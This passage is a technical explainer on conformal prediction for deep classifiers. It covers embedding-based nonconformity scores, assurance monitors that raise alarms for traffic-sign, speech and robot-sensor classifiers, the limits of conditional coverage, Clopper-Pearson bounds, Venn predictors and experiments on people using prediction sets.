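The penalty is zero when the anchor is closer to the example of its own class than to the example of the other class by at least $m$. With a margin of 1, distances of 2 and 2.5 give a penalty of 0.5, and distances of 2 and 3.5 give none. Most random triplets soon meet this condition, and training on them no longer changes the network. For the traffic signs, Boursinos and Koutsoukos looked for hard triplets, in which the example from the other class was closer to the anchor than the most distant example of the anchor's own class.

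Both designs produced tighter clusters on all three of their datasets. These are the average silhouettes on held-out data:

| Representation | Robot sensors | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Triplet network | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Siamese network | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches for an input's neighbours in every layer instead of one. If the network classifies an image of a panda as a school bus, some layer must have moved the image towards the wrong class. Its neighbours in the early layers may still be pandas, even though those in the last layer are school buses.

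The procedure runs the new input through the network and finds the $k$ nearest training examples in each layer. The nonconformity score of a label is the total number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. With $\Omega_\lambda$ for the list of neighbours' labels in layer $\lambda$,

$$\alpha(x,y)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\#\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq y\}.$$

The system then converts the scores to p-values in the usual way and predicts the label with the largest p-value, which is the prediction's credibility. Early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs, so Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which assigns similar inputs to the same bucket and searches only that bucket.

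They tested the method on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and German traffic signs, with 75 neighbours and 750 to 850 calibration examples. It hardly changed accuracy. On traffic signs, for example, accuracy was 93.6%, against 93.4% for the network alone. The more interesting test used inputs that the networks had not been trained for:

| Training data | Unfamiliar input | Average credibility | Average top softmax probability |
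|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel summarise this as credibility below 10%, against 20–50% for the plain network. Credibility was below 10% only for the handwritten digits; for the house numbers, it was 15% and 18%.

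The two columns are also on different scales. On familiar test images, credibility averages about 50% or more, while the softmax probability was nearly always above 80%. Both measures therefore fell a long way on unfamiliar inputs, and the averages alone don't show which one separates the two kinds of input better. Credibility has the practical advantage that the limit on its false alarms is known in advance, whereas an engineer has to measure the false alarms of a softmax threshold separately.

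Papernot and McDaniel also plotted accuracy against credibility because they thought the two should rise together. But credibility is a p-value, which doesn't have to rise with accuracy. If a network labelled every familiar image correctly, the credibility of its predictions would still range from near 0% to 100%, because some images are always stranger than others.

A person can also inspect the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images with high credibility for a label other than the recorded one, and found several whose recorded label was wrong. They also examined a network that had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class all showed basketball players, most with a similar ball in the air. Cropping out the ball changed the prediction to "racket".

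### An assurance monitor with three outputs

The 2021 monitor of Boursinos and Koutsoukos turns the prediction set into a signal for the rest of the system:

- If the set contains one label, the monitor outputs 1 and the system uses the prediction.
- If it contains several labels, the monitor rejects the input and asks for human intervention.
- If it is empty, the monitor outputs 0, meaning that no label is plausible.

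Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat sets with several labels separately from empty sets because the system might respond to them differently. Several labels can mean the user has asked for a lower error rate than the network can deliver, and an empty set can mean the input is unlike the training data.

Their example applies the nearest-centroid score on siamese embeddings to a photograph of a 60 km/h sign. For ε from 0.001 up to 0.004, the set contained the 50, 60 and 80 km/h signs. From 0.004 to 0.006 it contained 50 and 60, and from 0.006 to 0.0124, the highest value they report, it contained only 60. A label leaves the set when ε reaches its p-value, so the p-value of "80" was about 0.004. There were about 4,800 calibration images, so roughly 19 of them fitted their true labels as badly as this photograph fitted "80".

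Tests of the monitor used three datasets. The first had 5,456 readings from a wall-following robot that has 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses among four movements. The second had 7,501 one-second clips of speeches by five political leaders, with added household noise such as a running tap or a dishwasher. The third was the same collection of German traffic signs as in 2020. A tenth of each dataset was used for testing, and the rest was split 80 to 20 between training and calibration. The embeddings had 8, 32 and 128 numbers respectively.

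The user of such a monitor has to choose ε and can base it on the application's requirements. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also propose computing it as the smallest value at which no calibration example gets more than one label. They expect this value to work in operation if the inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, and in nearly every configuration it left no test input with more than one label.

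For the two ratio scores, suppose the nearest class average is at distance $d_1$ and the second nearest at $d_2$. The nearest class's label scores $d_1/d_2$, which is at most 1, and every other label scores at least $d_2/d_1$, which is at least 1. Let $q$ be the share of calibration examples whose true label scores 1 or more. This is the error rate of a classifier that always picks the nearest average. The nearest class's label then has a p-value of at least $q$, and every other label has a p-value of at most $q$.

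With a ratio score, the set is never empty if ε is below $q$, and never contains more than one label if ε is $q$ or higher. A monitor that uses this score can therefore raise only one kind of alarm at any given ε. With siamese embeddings and centroids, the computed ε for traffic signs was 0.038, so a monitor running at 0.01 could not return an empty set even for an image without a traffic sign.

The proposed rule puts ε at about $q$, where nearly every input gets exactly one label. An engineer who follows it has a classifier with a known average error rate, but almost no alarms. With the nearest-neighbour ratio on the robot's triplet embeddings, however, 38.6% of test inputs still had several labels at ε = 1. This could happen if the network gave inputs from different classes identical embeddings, since the ratio would then be zero divided by zero.

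### Which embeddings gave the smallest sets

The table gives the percentage of test inputs with an error, followed by the percentage with several labels, at ε = 0.01.

| Data | Representation | k-nearest-neighbour | Nearest-neighbour ratio | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Raw input | 0.7 / 72.1 | 1.0 / 57.9 | 0.5 / 96.9 |
| Robot | Ordinary classifier | 0 / 100 | 0.9 / 35.7 | 0.7 / 67.9 |
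| Robot | Triplet | 0 / 100 | 0.4 / 88.3 | 0 / 96.2 |
| Robot | Siamese | 0 / 100 | 0.4 / 71.8 | 0.2 / 45.8 |
| Speech | Raw input | 0 / 100 | 0.7 / 84.8 | 0.7 / 100 |
| Speech | Ordinary classifier | 0.9 / 6.7 | 0.9 / 6.9 | 0.5 / 78.2 |
| Speech | Triplet | 1.5 / 16.6 | 2.1 / 22.6 | 1.9 / 20.1 |
| Speech | Siamese | 0 / 100 | 0.9 / 16.1 | 1.5 / 14.8 |
| Signs | Raw input | 1.2 / 98.5 | too much memory | 0.9 / 100 |
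| Signs | Ordinary classifier | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0 | 0.9 / 71.8 |
| Signs | Triplet | 1.5 / 9.3 | 1.4 / 8.2 | 1.5 / 22.6 |
| Signs | Siamese | 0.9 / 7.4 | 0.8 / 9.5 | 1.2 / 8.7 |

Siamese training improved the centroid score, cutting the share of inputs given several labels from 71.8% to 8.7% on traffic signs and from 78.2% to 14.8% on speech. Boursinos and Koutsoukos recommend the centroid score because it performs about as well as the neighbour scores on distance-trained embeddings and needs less computation.

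However, the best results on speech and traffic signs came from ordinary classifiers combined with neighbour scores. For traffic signs, the nearest-neighbour ratio on an ordinary classifier's embeddings produced no sets with several labels at ε = 0.01. The computed ε was 0.003, compared with the 0.035 needed for the same score on siamese embeddings. Tighter clusters, as measured by the silhouette, did not mean smaller sets. When a class forms several separate groups, its average lies between them, but an input's nearest neighbour can still have the right label almost every time.

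The centroid score's poor result with an ordinary classifier may also be specific to that network. In the 2020 test, which used a different architecture (MobileNet) and smaller images, the centroid score on ordinary embeddings gave several labels for only 4.8% of signs, better than any centroid result from 2021, with or without distance training. The network's architecture, the training method and the score all interact, so an engineer has to compare combinations on the intended task. This comparison needs labelled data outside the calibration set to keep the coverage guarantee valid.

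At ε = 0.01, even the best combination raised an alarm for 35.7% of inputs, too many for the robot's monitor to be useful. The small network in the 2020 test chose the right movement 86.8% of the time, and conformal prediction can't reach a 1% error rate with such a classifier without returning many sets that contain several labels.

The opposite happened for traffic signs with an ordinary classifier's embeddings. With the nearest-neighbour ratio, 0.3% of signs were closest to an example of the wrong class, but the error rate at ε = 0.01 was 1.0%. Most of those errors must have been empty sets for signs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Boman therefore averages set sizes only over values of ε up to the classifier's own error rate, since users would rarely want a larger ε.

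The cells with 0% errors and 100% alarms come from ties. A count of 15 neighbours can take only 16 values. If more than 1% of calibration clips have no neighbour of their own class, they all share the maximum score of 15, and a label with that score has a p-value above 0.01. The monitor then can't exclude any label. On siamese speech embeddings this happened at ε = 0.01, but at 0.02 only 7.3% of clips had several labels. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) breaks ties in a similar neighbour score by adding a small random number to each one.

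### Error rates above ε

At ε = 0.01, the test error rate was above 1% in 9 of the 35 configurations with results. At ε = 0.02, it was above 2% in 13 of them. Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe the errors as bounded in most cases. The highest error rate at ε = 0.01 was 2.1%, for speech with triplet embeddings and the nearest-neighbour ratio. This is about 16 errors in 750 clips, compared with the 7.5 expected at a rate of 1%.

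Chance is one possible cause. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, fewer than one test in 200 would produce 16 or more errors. But the true error rate also depends on which clips happened to be in the calibration set of about 1,350, and allowing for this raises the probability to about one in 40. The observed error rate was also the highest of 35, and the highest of many results often looks surprising when considered alone.

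However, all twelve triplet results for speech and traffic signs, at both values of ε, were above the requested rate. These results are not independent, because three scores shared each network and each test set. Still, the excess appeared on both datasets, which makes chance a less plausible explanation.

The formula for the p-value can't account for eight extra errors. Boursinos and Koutsoukos divide the number of calibration examples that are at least as strange as the new input by $n$, without counting the new input itself. The guarantee requires counting it, but with 1,350 calibration clips, leaving it out raises the expected error rate only from 0.96% to 1.04%, or by about half an error in 750 clips.

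A third possibility is that the calibration data also influenced the network. Boursinos and Koutsoukos set aside a fifth of the non-test data for "calibration and/or validation", so the same examples may have served both purposes. If those examples helped decide when to stop training, or which triplets to train on, error rates would tend to be too high, as they are when a network trains on its calibration set. Any such effect must have been small for the sign classifier with ordinary training, because its error rates at ε = 0.01 were between 0.9% and 1.0%. The triplet networks also required choosing how to select triplets, which might explain why they differ.

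The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Repeating the experiment with many random splits would show whether the average error rate is above ε, and calibrating on data not used in training would test the third explanation directly.

### Run time and memory

A monitor has to finish before the next input arrives. Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured the average time per traffic sign and the total memory on a desktop computer with a graphics card:

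| Score | Raw images | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour | 654 ms, 8.9 GB | 0.5–0.6 ms, 70 MB |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio | too much memory | 22–25 ms, 1.4 GB |
| Nearest centroid | 4.8 ms, 2.1 GB | 0.6–0.7 ms, 38 MB |

Embeddings made the k-nearest-neighbour score about a thousand times faster and cut its memory use by a factor of more than 100. A camera that takes 30 images a second allows 33 milliseconds for each, so only the embedding versions and the raw centroid score would be fast enough. The way an embedding was trained made almost no difference to the time or memory it needed.

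The nearest-neighbour ratio is slower than the k-nearest-neighbour score because it needs the closest example in every class. With 43 types of sign, it takes 43 searches per image instead of one. The ratio gave the smallest sets on ordinary sign embeddings, but the k-nearest-neighbour score was almost as good (0.1% of images had several labels) and took about a fortieth of the time.

In the 2020 test, computing a softmax score took about 7 milliseconds per sign, as did computing a k-nearest-neighbour or centroid score on embeddings. Nearly all of that time probably went into running the network, which the car has to do anyway. Comparing the resulting embedding with a few thousand others adds little time.

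Storage can shrink further if the monitor keeps fewer examples. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) stores only the most typical tenth of the training embeddings and raises an alarm when a new input is too far, on average, from the stored examples of its predicted class. In 16 tests with objects from unfamiliar classes, it tied for the best average rank among five monitors. Its threshold comes from the overlap between the distances of correctly and wrongly classified training examples, so it has no coverage guarantee. A conformal monitor could discard examples in the same way and keep its guarantee, as long as engineers recompute the calibration scores with the smaller store.

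### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

For deep classifiers, researchers now mostly use softmax scores. The hinge score is now usually called LAC (least ambiguous classifier) or THR (threshold). Boursinos and Koutsoukos left it out of their 2020 results because it performed badly, so its popularity doesn't make it a safe choice for every network.

The usual objection to LAC is that its sets don't adapt enough to the difficulty of each image. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes them as similar in size for easy and hard inputs. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), a method from 2020, address this by adding up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to the proposed one. To avoid sets that are too large, the method counts only a random fraction $u$ of the proposed label's own probability:

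$$S_{\text{APS}}(x,y)=\sum_{j:\,\hat p_j>\hat p_y}\hat p_j+u\,\hat p_y .$$

With $u = 0.5$, the image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 has scores of 0.35 for a left turn, 0.845 for a right turn and 0.995 for a slippery road.

With many classes, APS has to add up a long tail of tiny and unreliable probabilities. Its sets are much larger than LAC's, as *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, although APS covers subgroups of the data better, according to *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025). Regularised APS (RAPS) adds a penalty for labels far down the list:

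$$S_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y)=S_{\text{APS}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\text{rank}(y)-k_{\text{reg}}\bigr).$$

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) sets $\lambda=0.01$ and $k_{\text{reg}}=5$, which adds 0.25 to the score of the 30th most likely label and usually keeps it out of the set. A newer variant, SAPS, keeps only the largest probability and otherwise uses the label's rank. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* compares LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS, using the public software library TorchCP for RAPS and SAPS.

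Neighbour scores are still used, mainly where softmax probabilities are poorly suited to the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) applies one such method, CONFINE, to language models. CONFINE compares an input's average distance to the nearest examples of the proposed label with its average distance to the nearest examples of other labels. It searches only one chosen layer, which takes less computation than searching every layer, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does.

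Feng and colleagues apply neighbour scores to large pre-trained models that connect images with text. Such a model may give similar probabilities to "cat", "fox" and "dog" because nobody trained it to separate them, so a prediction set based on softmax scores includes all three. Their method first learns a task-specific measure of distance from labelled embeddings. It then builds two prediction sets with different neighbour scores and returns the labels that appear in both. The combined set misses the true label whenever either set does, so the sum of their error rates must not exceed the user's chosen ε.

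## What the level says about the predictions a system acts on

A monitor running at ε = 0.05 makes errors on at most 5% of its inputs on average. But a robot or car acts only on the inputs whose prediction set contains a single label, and the error rate among these can be much higher than 5%.

### Errors among the accepted predictions

Suppose the monitor processes 1,000 inputs, raises an alarm for 800 and accepts the other 200. At ε = 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 sets may miss the true label. If all 50 are among the accepted predictions, a quarter of the predictions the system acts on are wrong, even though coverage is still 95%.

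An accepted prediction is wrong when its one-label set misses the true label, which counts as a coverage error. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong and accepted})}{\Pr(\text{accepted})}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\Pr(\text{accepted})}.$$

This worst case always occurs when there are only two possible labels and no empty sets, because a set with both labels can't be wrong. With more labels, some errors can be in sets that raise an alarm anyway.

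In Boursinos and Koutsoukos's wall-following robot example, using triplet embeddings and the nearest-neighbour ratio at ε = 0.02, the prediction sets missed the correct movement for 1% of test readings and contained several movements for 71.1%. At most 28.9% of the predictions were therefore accepted, and up to 3.5% of those could be wrong. The actual share may be lower, because the 1% includes errors in sets with several labels. But the test had only about 546 readings, so 1% is five or six errors, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The guarantee itself would allow 2% errors overall, or 6.9% of the accepted predictions.

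Choosing a smaller ε doesn't necessarily help. At ε = 0.01, the same monitor had 0.4% errors and 88.3% alarms, so the error rate among accepted predictions was at most 3.4%, almost unchanged. The guarantee now allows a rate of up to 8.5%, more than before, because the share of accepted predictions fell by a larger proportion than ε did. The robot would lose 60% of the predictions it can use, with no visible improvement in those that remain.

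When a monitor raises few alarms, the error limit ε for all predictions also roughly holds for the ones it accepts. The best traffic-sign monitors from the same experiments accepted nearly every image at ε = 0.01, so at most about 1% of their accepted predictions were wrong.

### Average coverage and coverage for each input

Statisticians call the standard guarantee marginal coverage, because it averages over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that the set is reliable for each particular input $x$:

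$$\Pr\bigl(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\bigr)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time, so a 22-year-old can't rely on the 95% figure for their own range.

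Users do mistake a level that holds on average for one that holds for each prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals, which applies the 95% to a single computed interval.

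### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

No method can give a useful guarantee of conditional coverage without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved this for numerical predictions, where the guarantee would require intervals that are infinitely long on average. Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof that also works for a finite list of labels.

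Suppose a sign reader has 43 labels, and a particular photograph $x_0$ has no chance of being in the recorded data. In the real world, $x_0$ shows an ordinary left-turn sign. In a second world, everything is the same except that any image exactly equal to $x_0$ gets a label drawn at random from the 43. Because the recorded data don't include $x_0$, they can't be used to tell which world they came from, so the method has to treat $x_0$ the same way in both.

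In the altered world, a set of $m$ labels contains the true label with probability $m/43$. For 95% coverage at $x_0$, the average set must then have at least 0.95 × 43, or 40.9, labels. Since the method can't tell the worlds apart, it also needs sets of this size for $x_0$ in the real one, however clear the photograph. For $K$ labels,

$$\mathbb E\,|C(x_0)|\ge(1-\varepsilon)K.$$

A method could do equally well without using the image, by returning all 43 labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

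There are only finitely many digital images, so $x_0$ may have some tiny probability $\pi$ of occurring. The same proof then gives a minimum of $(1-\varepsilon-n\pi)K$, where $n$ is the number of recorded images. If $n$ is 24,000 and $\pi$ is one in a billion, the minimum falls by about a thousandth of a label.

If the argument has a weak point, it is the altered world. Few engineers would believe that one exact arrangement of pixels has a random label while every neighbouring image shows a left turn. If they are willing to assume that label probabilities change smoothly from image to image, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow. The theorem also does not determine how a method performs on real images. An ordinary conformal predictor might have close to 95% coverage on most road signs, but nobody can guarantee this without an assumption such as smoothness.

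Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker goal was possible: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs. An easy but wasteful way to reach it is to run the method at a smaller ε, such as ε = 0.005 when $\delta$ = 0.1. Even if all the errors fall in one group with a tenth of the inputs, the error rate there is 0.005/0.1 = 5%, by the same division as for accepted predictions.

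For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Let $L(1-\beta)$ be the shortest average interval that has coverage $1-\beta$ when the distribution is fully known. If no single input has positive probability, any method that reaches the goal has

$$\text{average length}\ge\inf_{0\le c\le1}\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-c\varepsilon}\,L(1-c\varepsilon\delta).$$

At $c=1$, the right-hand side is the length of a 99.5% interval. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to methods that have a higher target coverage but occasionally return an empty set, which reduces the length by at most 5%.

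Finite data can't distinguish random variation in the outcomes from an extremely fine pattern in the inputs. If there is such a pattern, the inputs on which the method fails form a group. If that group were more than 0.5% of all inputs, adding other inputs until it reached 10% would give a large enough group with an error rate above the 5% allowed. The overall error rate therefore can't exceed 0.5%.

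### Separate guarantees for chosen groups

Engineers can again get useful guarantees if they choose the groups in advance. The simplest method divides the inputs into groups that don't overlap, such as day, dusk and night, and computes a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each group. Within each group, the calibration examples and new examples are still exchangeable, so the usual proof applies.

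The groups can also be the labels themselves. To test the label $y$, the system then compares the new input only with the $n_y$ calibration examples of that label:

$$p(y)=\frac{1+\#\{i:Y_i=y,\;S_i\ge S(x,y)\}}{n_y+1}.$$

This prevents a low average error rate from hiding a high error rate on rare classes, but it needs enough examples of each class. At ε = 0.01, the system can't exclude a label with fewer than 99 calibration examples. The traffic-sign monitor had about 4,800 calibration images for 43 types of sign, or 112 per type on average. If one rare type had fewer than 99, its label would be in every prediction set, and nearly every image would raise an alarm.

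*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies this problem with photographs of plants and animals, where many species are rare. It simulates an expert who recognises the right species whenever it is in the prediction set, so the expert's accuracy on a species equals the coverage for that species. When the softmax score was adjusted for how common each species is, the lowest accuracies rose and the highest fell only slightly. The adjustment is a compromise between using one threshold for all species and a separate threshold for each.

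Groups often overlap. For example, it can be both dark and raining. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input and using the largest threshold. This keeps coverage in each group, but the prediction sets grow as the family of groups becomes richer. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. For all balls in a space of $d$ dimensions, it is $d+1$. They prove that intervals of this kind are nearly optimal when the VC dimension is small compared with $\delta n/(\log n)^2$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\delta$ is the smallest share of inputs that a group may contain. For balls that contain at least a tenth of the inputs in an embedding of 128 numbers, the VC dimension is 129, and the expression only reaches that value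 at about 190,000 calibration examples.

A later method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès fits a single threshold that varies with the input. With a family $\mathcal G$ of groups, the threshold is

$$q(x)=\beta_0+\sum_{G\in\mathcal G}\beta_G\,\mathbf 1[x\in G].$$

Quantile regression chooses the coefficients so that roughly a share ε of the scores in every group lies above the threshold. The fit includes the new input with its proposed label, for the same reason that an ordinary p-value counts it. Suppose the fit gives a base threshold of 0.70, plus 0.10 at night and 0.05 in rain. On a rainy night, a label stays in the set if its score is at most 0.85. Coverage is guaranteed for night images and for rain images, but not separately for rainy-night images unless the engineers add them as another group. Hullman and colleagues note that coverage by group requires more data than marginal coverage.

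*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes another compromise, a method by Zhang and Candès that gets approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### Bounding the error of accepted predictions directly

Whether a prediction is accepted depends on its prediction set, which depends on the calibration data, so engineers cannot fix the group of accepted predictions in advance. They can avoid this with an acceptance rule that uses only the trained network, such as requiring a top softmax probability of at least 0.9. They then count the network's errors among the accepted calibration examples. If the rule accepts 300 examples and the network gets 3 wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could be higher.

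A Clopper–Pearson interval, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934, allows for this. If $s$ of $m$ answers are correct, its one-sided lower limit is the accuracy at which getting $s$ or more right has a probability of exactly α. When all the answers are correct, this means

$$\theta^m=\alpha,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\alpha^{1/m}.$$

With 200 correct answers out of 200 and α = 0.05, the lower limit on accuracy is 98.5%. A less accurate network would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 200 right. With 3 errors in 300 answers, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.6% on the error rate.

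Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, use these intervals to give each prediction a confidence range. They sort the calibration examples into bins by the network's confidence score, count the correct predictions in each bin and compute an interval for the network's accuracy on that bin. A new prediction receives the interval of its bin. To make all $K$ intervals correct at once with probability $1-\delta$, they allow each bin a failure probability of $\delta/K$.

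Their intervals have an upper limit as well as a lower one, which makes the lower limit slightly weaker. For 200 correct out of 200, the lower limit is 98.2% instead of 98.5% with a single bin, and 97.0% with ten bins.

Unlike marginal coverage, this guarantee concerns one fixed calibration set. With 95% probability over the draw of that set, every interval contains the true accuracy of its bin from then on. That accuracy is still an average over the bin, which may mix easy signs with hard ones. Park and colleagues also require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the guarantee does not cover changed conditions or adversarial examples.

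The same bounds can be used to decide when to rely on a fast network instead of a slower, more accurate one. Park and colleagues use the slow network only when the fast one's confidence is below a threshold. They estimate how often the two networks disagree above that threshold and which one is right when they do. They then use the resulting intervals to choose the lowest threshold at which the combination should make at most a stated number of extra errors compared with the slow network alone.

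Engineers who try many thresholds need to account for the number they try, since one threshold may look good by luck. If they compare ten thresholds fixed in advance, they can give each bound a tenth of the total failure probability. Alternatively, they can choose a threshold on one set of examples and test it on another.

The number of examples limits how strong a claim can be. Showing an accuracy of 99.9% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 accepted examples with no errors. Statisticians are still working on guarantees for selected predictions and for individual actions. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to clinical actions, cites several papers from 2026 on both subjects.

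### Venn predictors

A Venn predictor, a method by Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov from the early 2000s, gives a range of probabilities for each label. It sorts examples into categories, for instance by predicted label and confidence. It then adds the new input to its category with each possible label in turn, and each time computes the fraction of examples in the category that have each label.

Suppose a new image falls into a category with 99 calibration examples, of which 95 are left turns. Adding the new image gives 96 left turns out of 100 if it is a left turn and 95 if it isn't, so the predictor reports a probability of 0.95 to 0.96 for a left turn.

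Of these numbers, the one computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated, again because the new example is equally likely to be any of the 100 in the bag. If 96 of the 100 are left turns, the chance that the new one is a left turn is 0.96. The user doesn't know the true label and so can't tell which number to use, but the difference between them is negligible when the category is large.

The width of a Venn predictor's range is easy to misread because it reflects the uncertainty about the new label, but not the chance that the true accuracy is lower than the accuracy on the examples. With 9 correct examples out of 9, the predictor reports 0.9 to 1 for the predicted label, while the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit is only 72%. An engineer who has to certify a minimum accuracy needs the Clopper–Pearson limit.

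### Uncertainty wrappers

Park and colleagues group predictions into bins using only the network's own output, so a dark, rainy image may fall in the same bin as a clear one. Kläs and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, group inputs using outside information. Their uncertainty wrapper leaves the network unchanged and adds a decision tree that sorts inputs by factors such as rain, darkness and the size of the sign in the image.

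For each leaf of the tree, the wrapper uses labelled examples to compute an upper bound on the error rate. Suppose one leaf contains 1,000 images of large signs in dry daylight, and the network misclassifies 5 of them. The 95% upper bound is then 1.05%. Another leaf contains 60 images from rainy nights, of which the network misclassifies 9, so its upper bound is about 25%. The car can therefore use the same network much more cautiously on rainy nights, and an engineer can see why from the tree.

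The wrapper has a second part for inputs outside the intended use. A network built for German signs might receive images from another country, and the calibration data don't measure its error rate there. The wrapper therefore estimates the probability that the current situation is within scope, for example from the car's position, and combines this with the bound from the tree. The main weakness is that the list of factors may be incomplete. If fog affects the error rate but isn't on the list, foggy and clear images share a leaf and get the same bound.

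### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a better option than acting on the prediction. The easiest response is to check the next camera frame, which may be clearer. In other work, Boursinos and Koutsoukos found that conformal prediction performs worse on sequences, where a single frame may hold only part of the information. They proposed a feedback loop that queries the sensors until only one candidate label remains.

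The robot takes nine readings a second. If successive readings were independent, an acceptance rate of 28.9% would give it a usable prediction after about 0.4 seconds on average. In practice, successive readings are nearly the same, so one alarm is likely to follow another.

Repeated queries also expose a system to the higher error rate among accepted predictions. If 5% of all readings lead to a wrong accepted prediction and 15% to a right one, a robot that keeps querying until it gets a single label will be wrong a quarter of the time, even with independent readings. A safer design limits the number of queries and divides ε among them. With at most five readings at ε = 0.01 each, the probability that any set misses its true label is at most 5%, whether or not the readings are independent. The robot then has at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong label, although it will sometimes end up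 with none.

When more readings don't help, another controller can take over. Park and colleagues describe a robot that stops unless its confidence that the next action is safe exceeds a threshold. Stopping suits a robot in a corridor better than a car on a motorway. The fallback also makes errors, which matter more when alarms are frequent. If alarms occur 80% of the time, a fallback that is wrong 10% of the time adds 8 percentage points to the error rate of the whole system.

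The remaining option is to ask a person for help. The wall-following robot takes nine readings a second and 71.1% of them raise an alarm, so it would ask 6.4 times a second. This option therefore works only when alarms are rare or decisions are slow. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide which of several experts should receive a case, whereas earlier work had considered only one expert.

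### What people do with prediction sets

A person who takes over from the system can use the prediction set as a shortlist. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised experiment, with 450 paid participants, that tested whether this helps. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming objects shown for 0.22 seconds, labelling the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. A third got no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set made with the RAPS score.

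Both kinds of set had the same coverage by design, and participants knew the coverage. The conformal sets varied in size and were smaller on average. The last column gives the p-value for the test of whether people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels.

| Task | Model's top label correct | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.01 |
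| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.02 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.0008 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels on all three tasks, and also more accurate than people without help. On emotions, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. People were not consistently faster. Conformal sets contain fewer labels and also show by their size how unsure the model is, and the experiment can't fully separate these two explanations for the higher accuracy. In a follow-up with 150 more people, less efficient conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, lowered accuracy on emotions to 56.9%, which suggests that set size matters a good deal.

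These results support showing people conformal sets, but they are weaker evidence for handing decisions to a person after an alarm. Participants saw a set for every example, and the sets helped most when they contained a single label. A monitor would accept those cases and pass on only the ones with several labels. People without help also did worse on examples with large sets, so a person who takes over gets cases that are hard for people too.

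On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. On the emotion task, the model's accuracy was 67.2%, and that of people with its help was 59.1%. On object classes where the model did badly, such as bandages and batteries, its prediction sets tended to make people less accurate than they were alone. The participants were members of the public, and trained drivers or doctors might use the sets differently.

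Other experiments found smaller benefits. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that people labeling easy images did no better when shown prediction sets than when shown one label or a fixed number of labels, and sometimes did worse. On images unlike the training data, the sets had some advantage, especially when small.

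A designer can also force people to choose from the set. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Straitouri and co-authors showed that this can work better than leaving the choice open, but Cresswell and colleagues point out that the first of the Straitouri studies used simulated experts. A person forced to choose from the set can't be right when it misses the true label, so at 95% coverage, accuracy can't exceed 95%.

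Sometimes it may be better not to show a prediction set. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) treats whether to show one as a decision that a system can learn. It uses answers from people who labelled noisy images in 16 categories, either alone or with a prediction set. For every image, 16 people had each seen a set of a different size, from 1 label to all 16, so the effect of set size can be compared on the same image.

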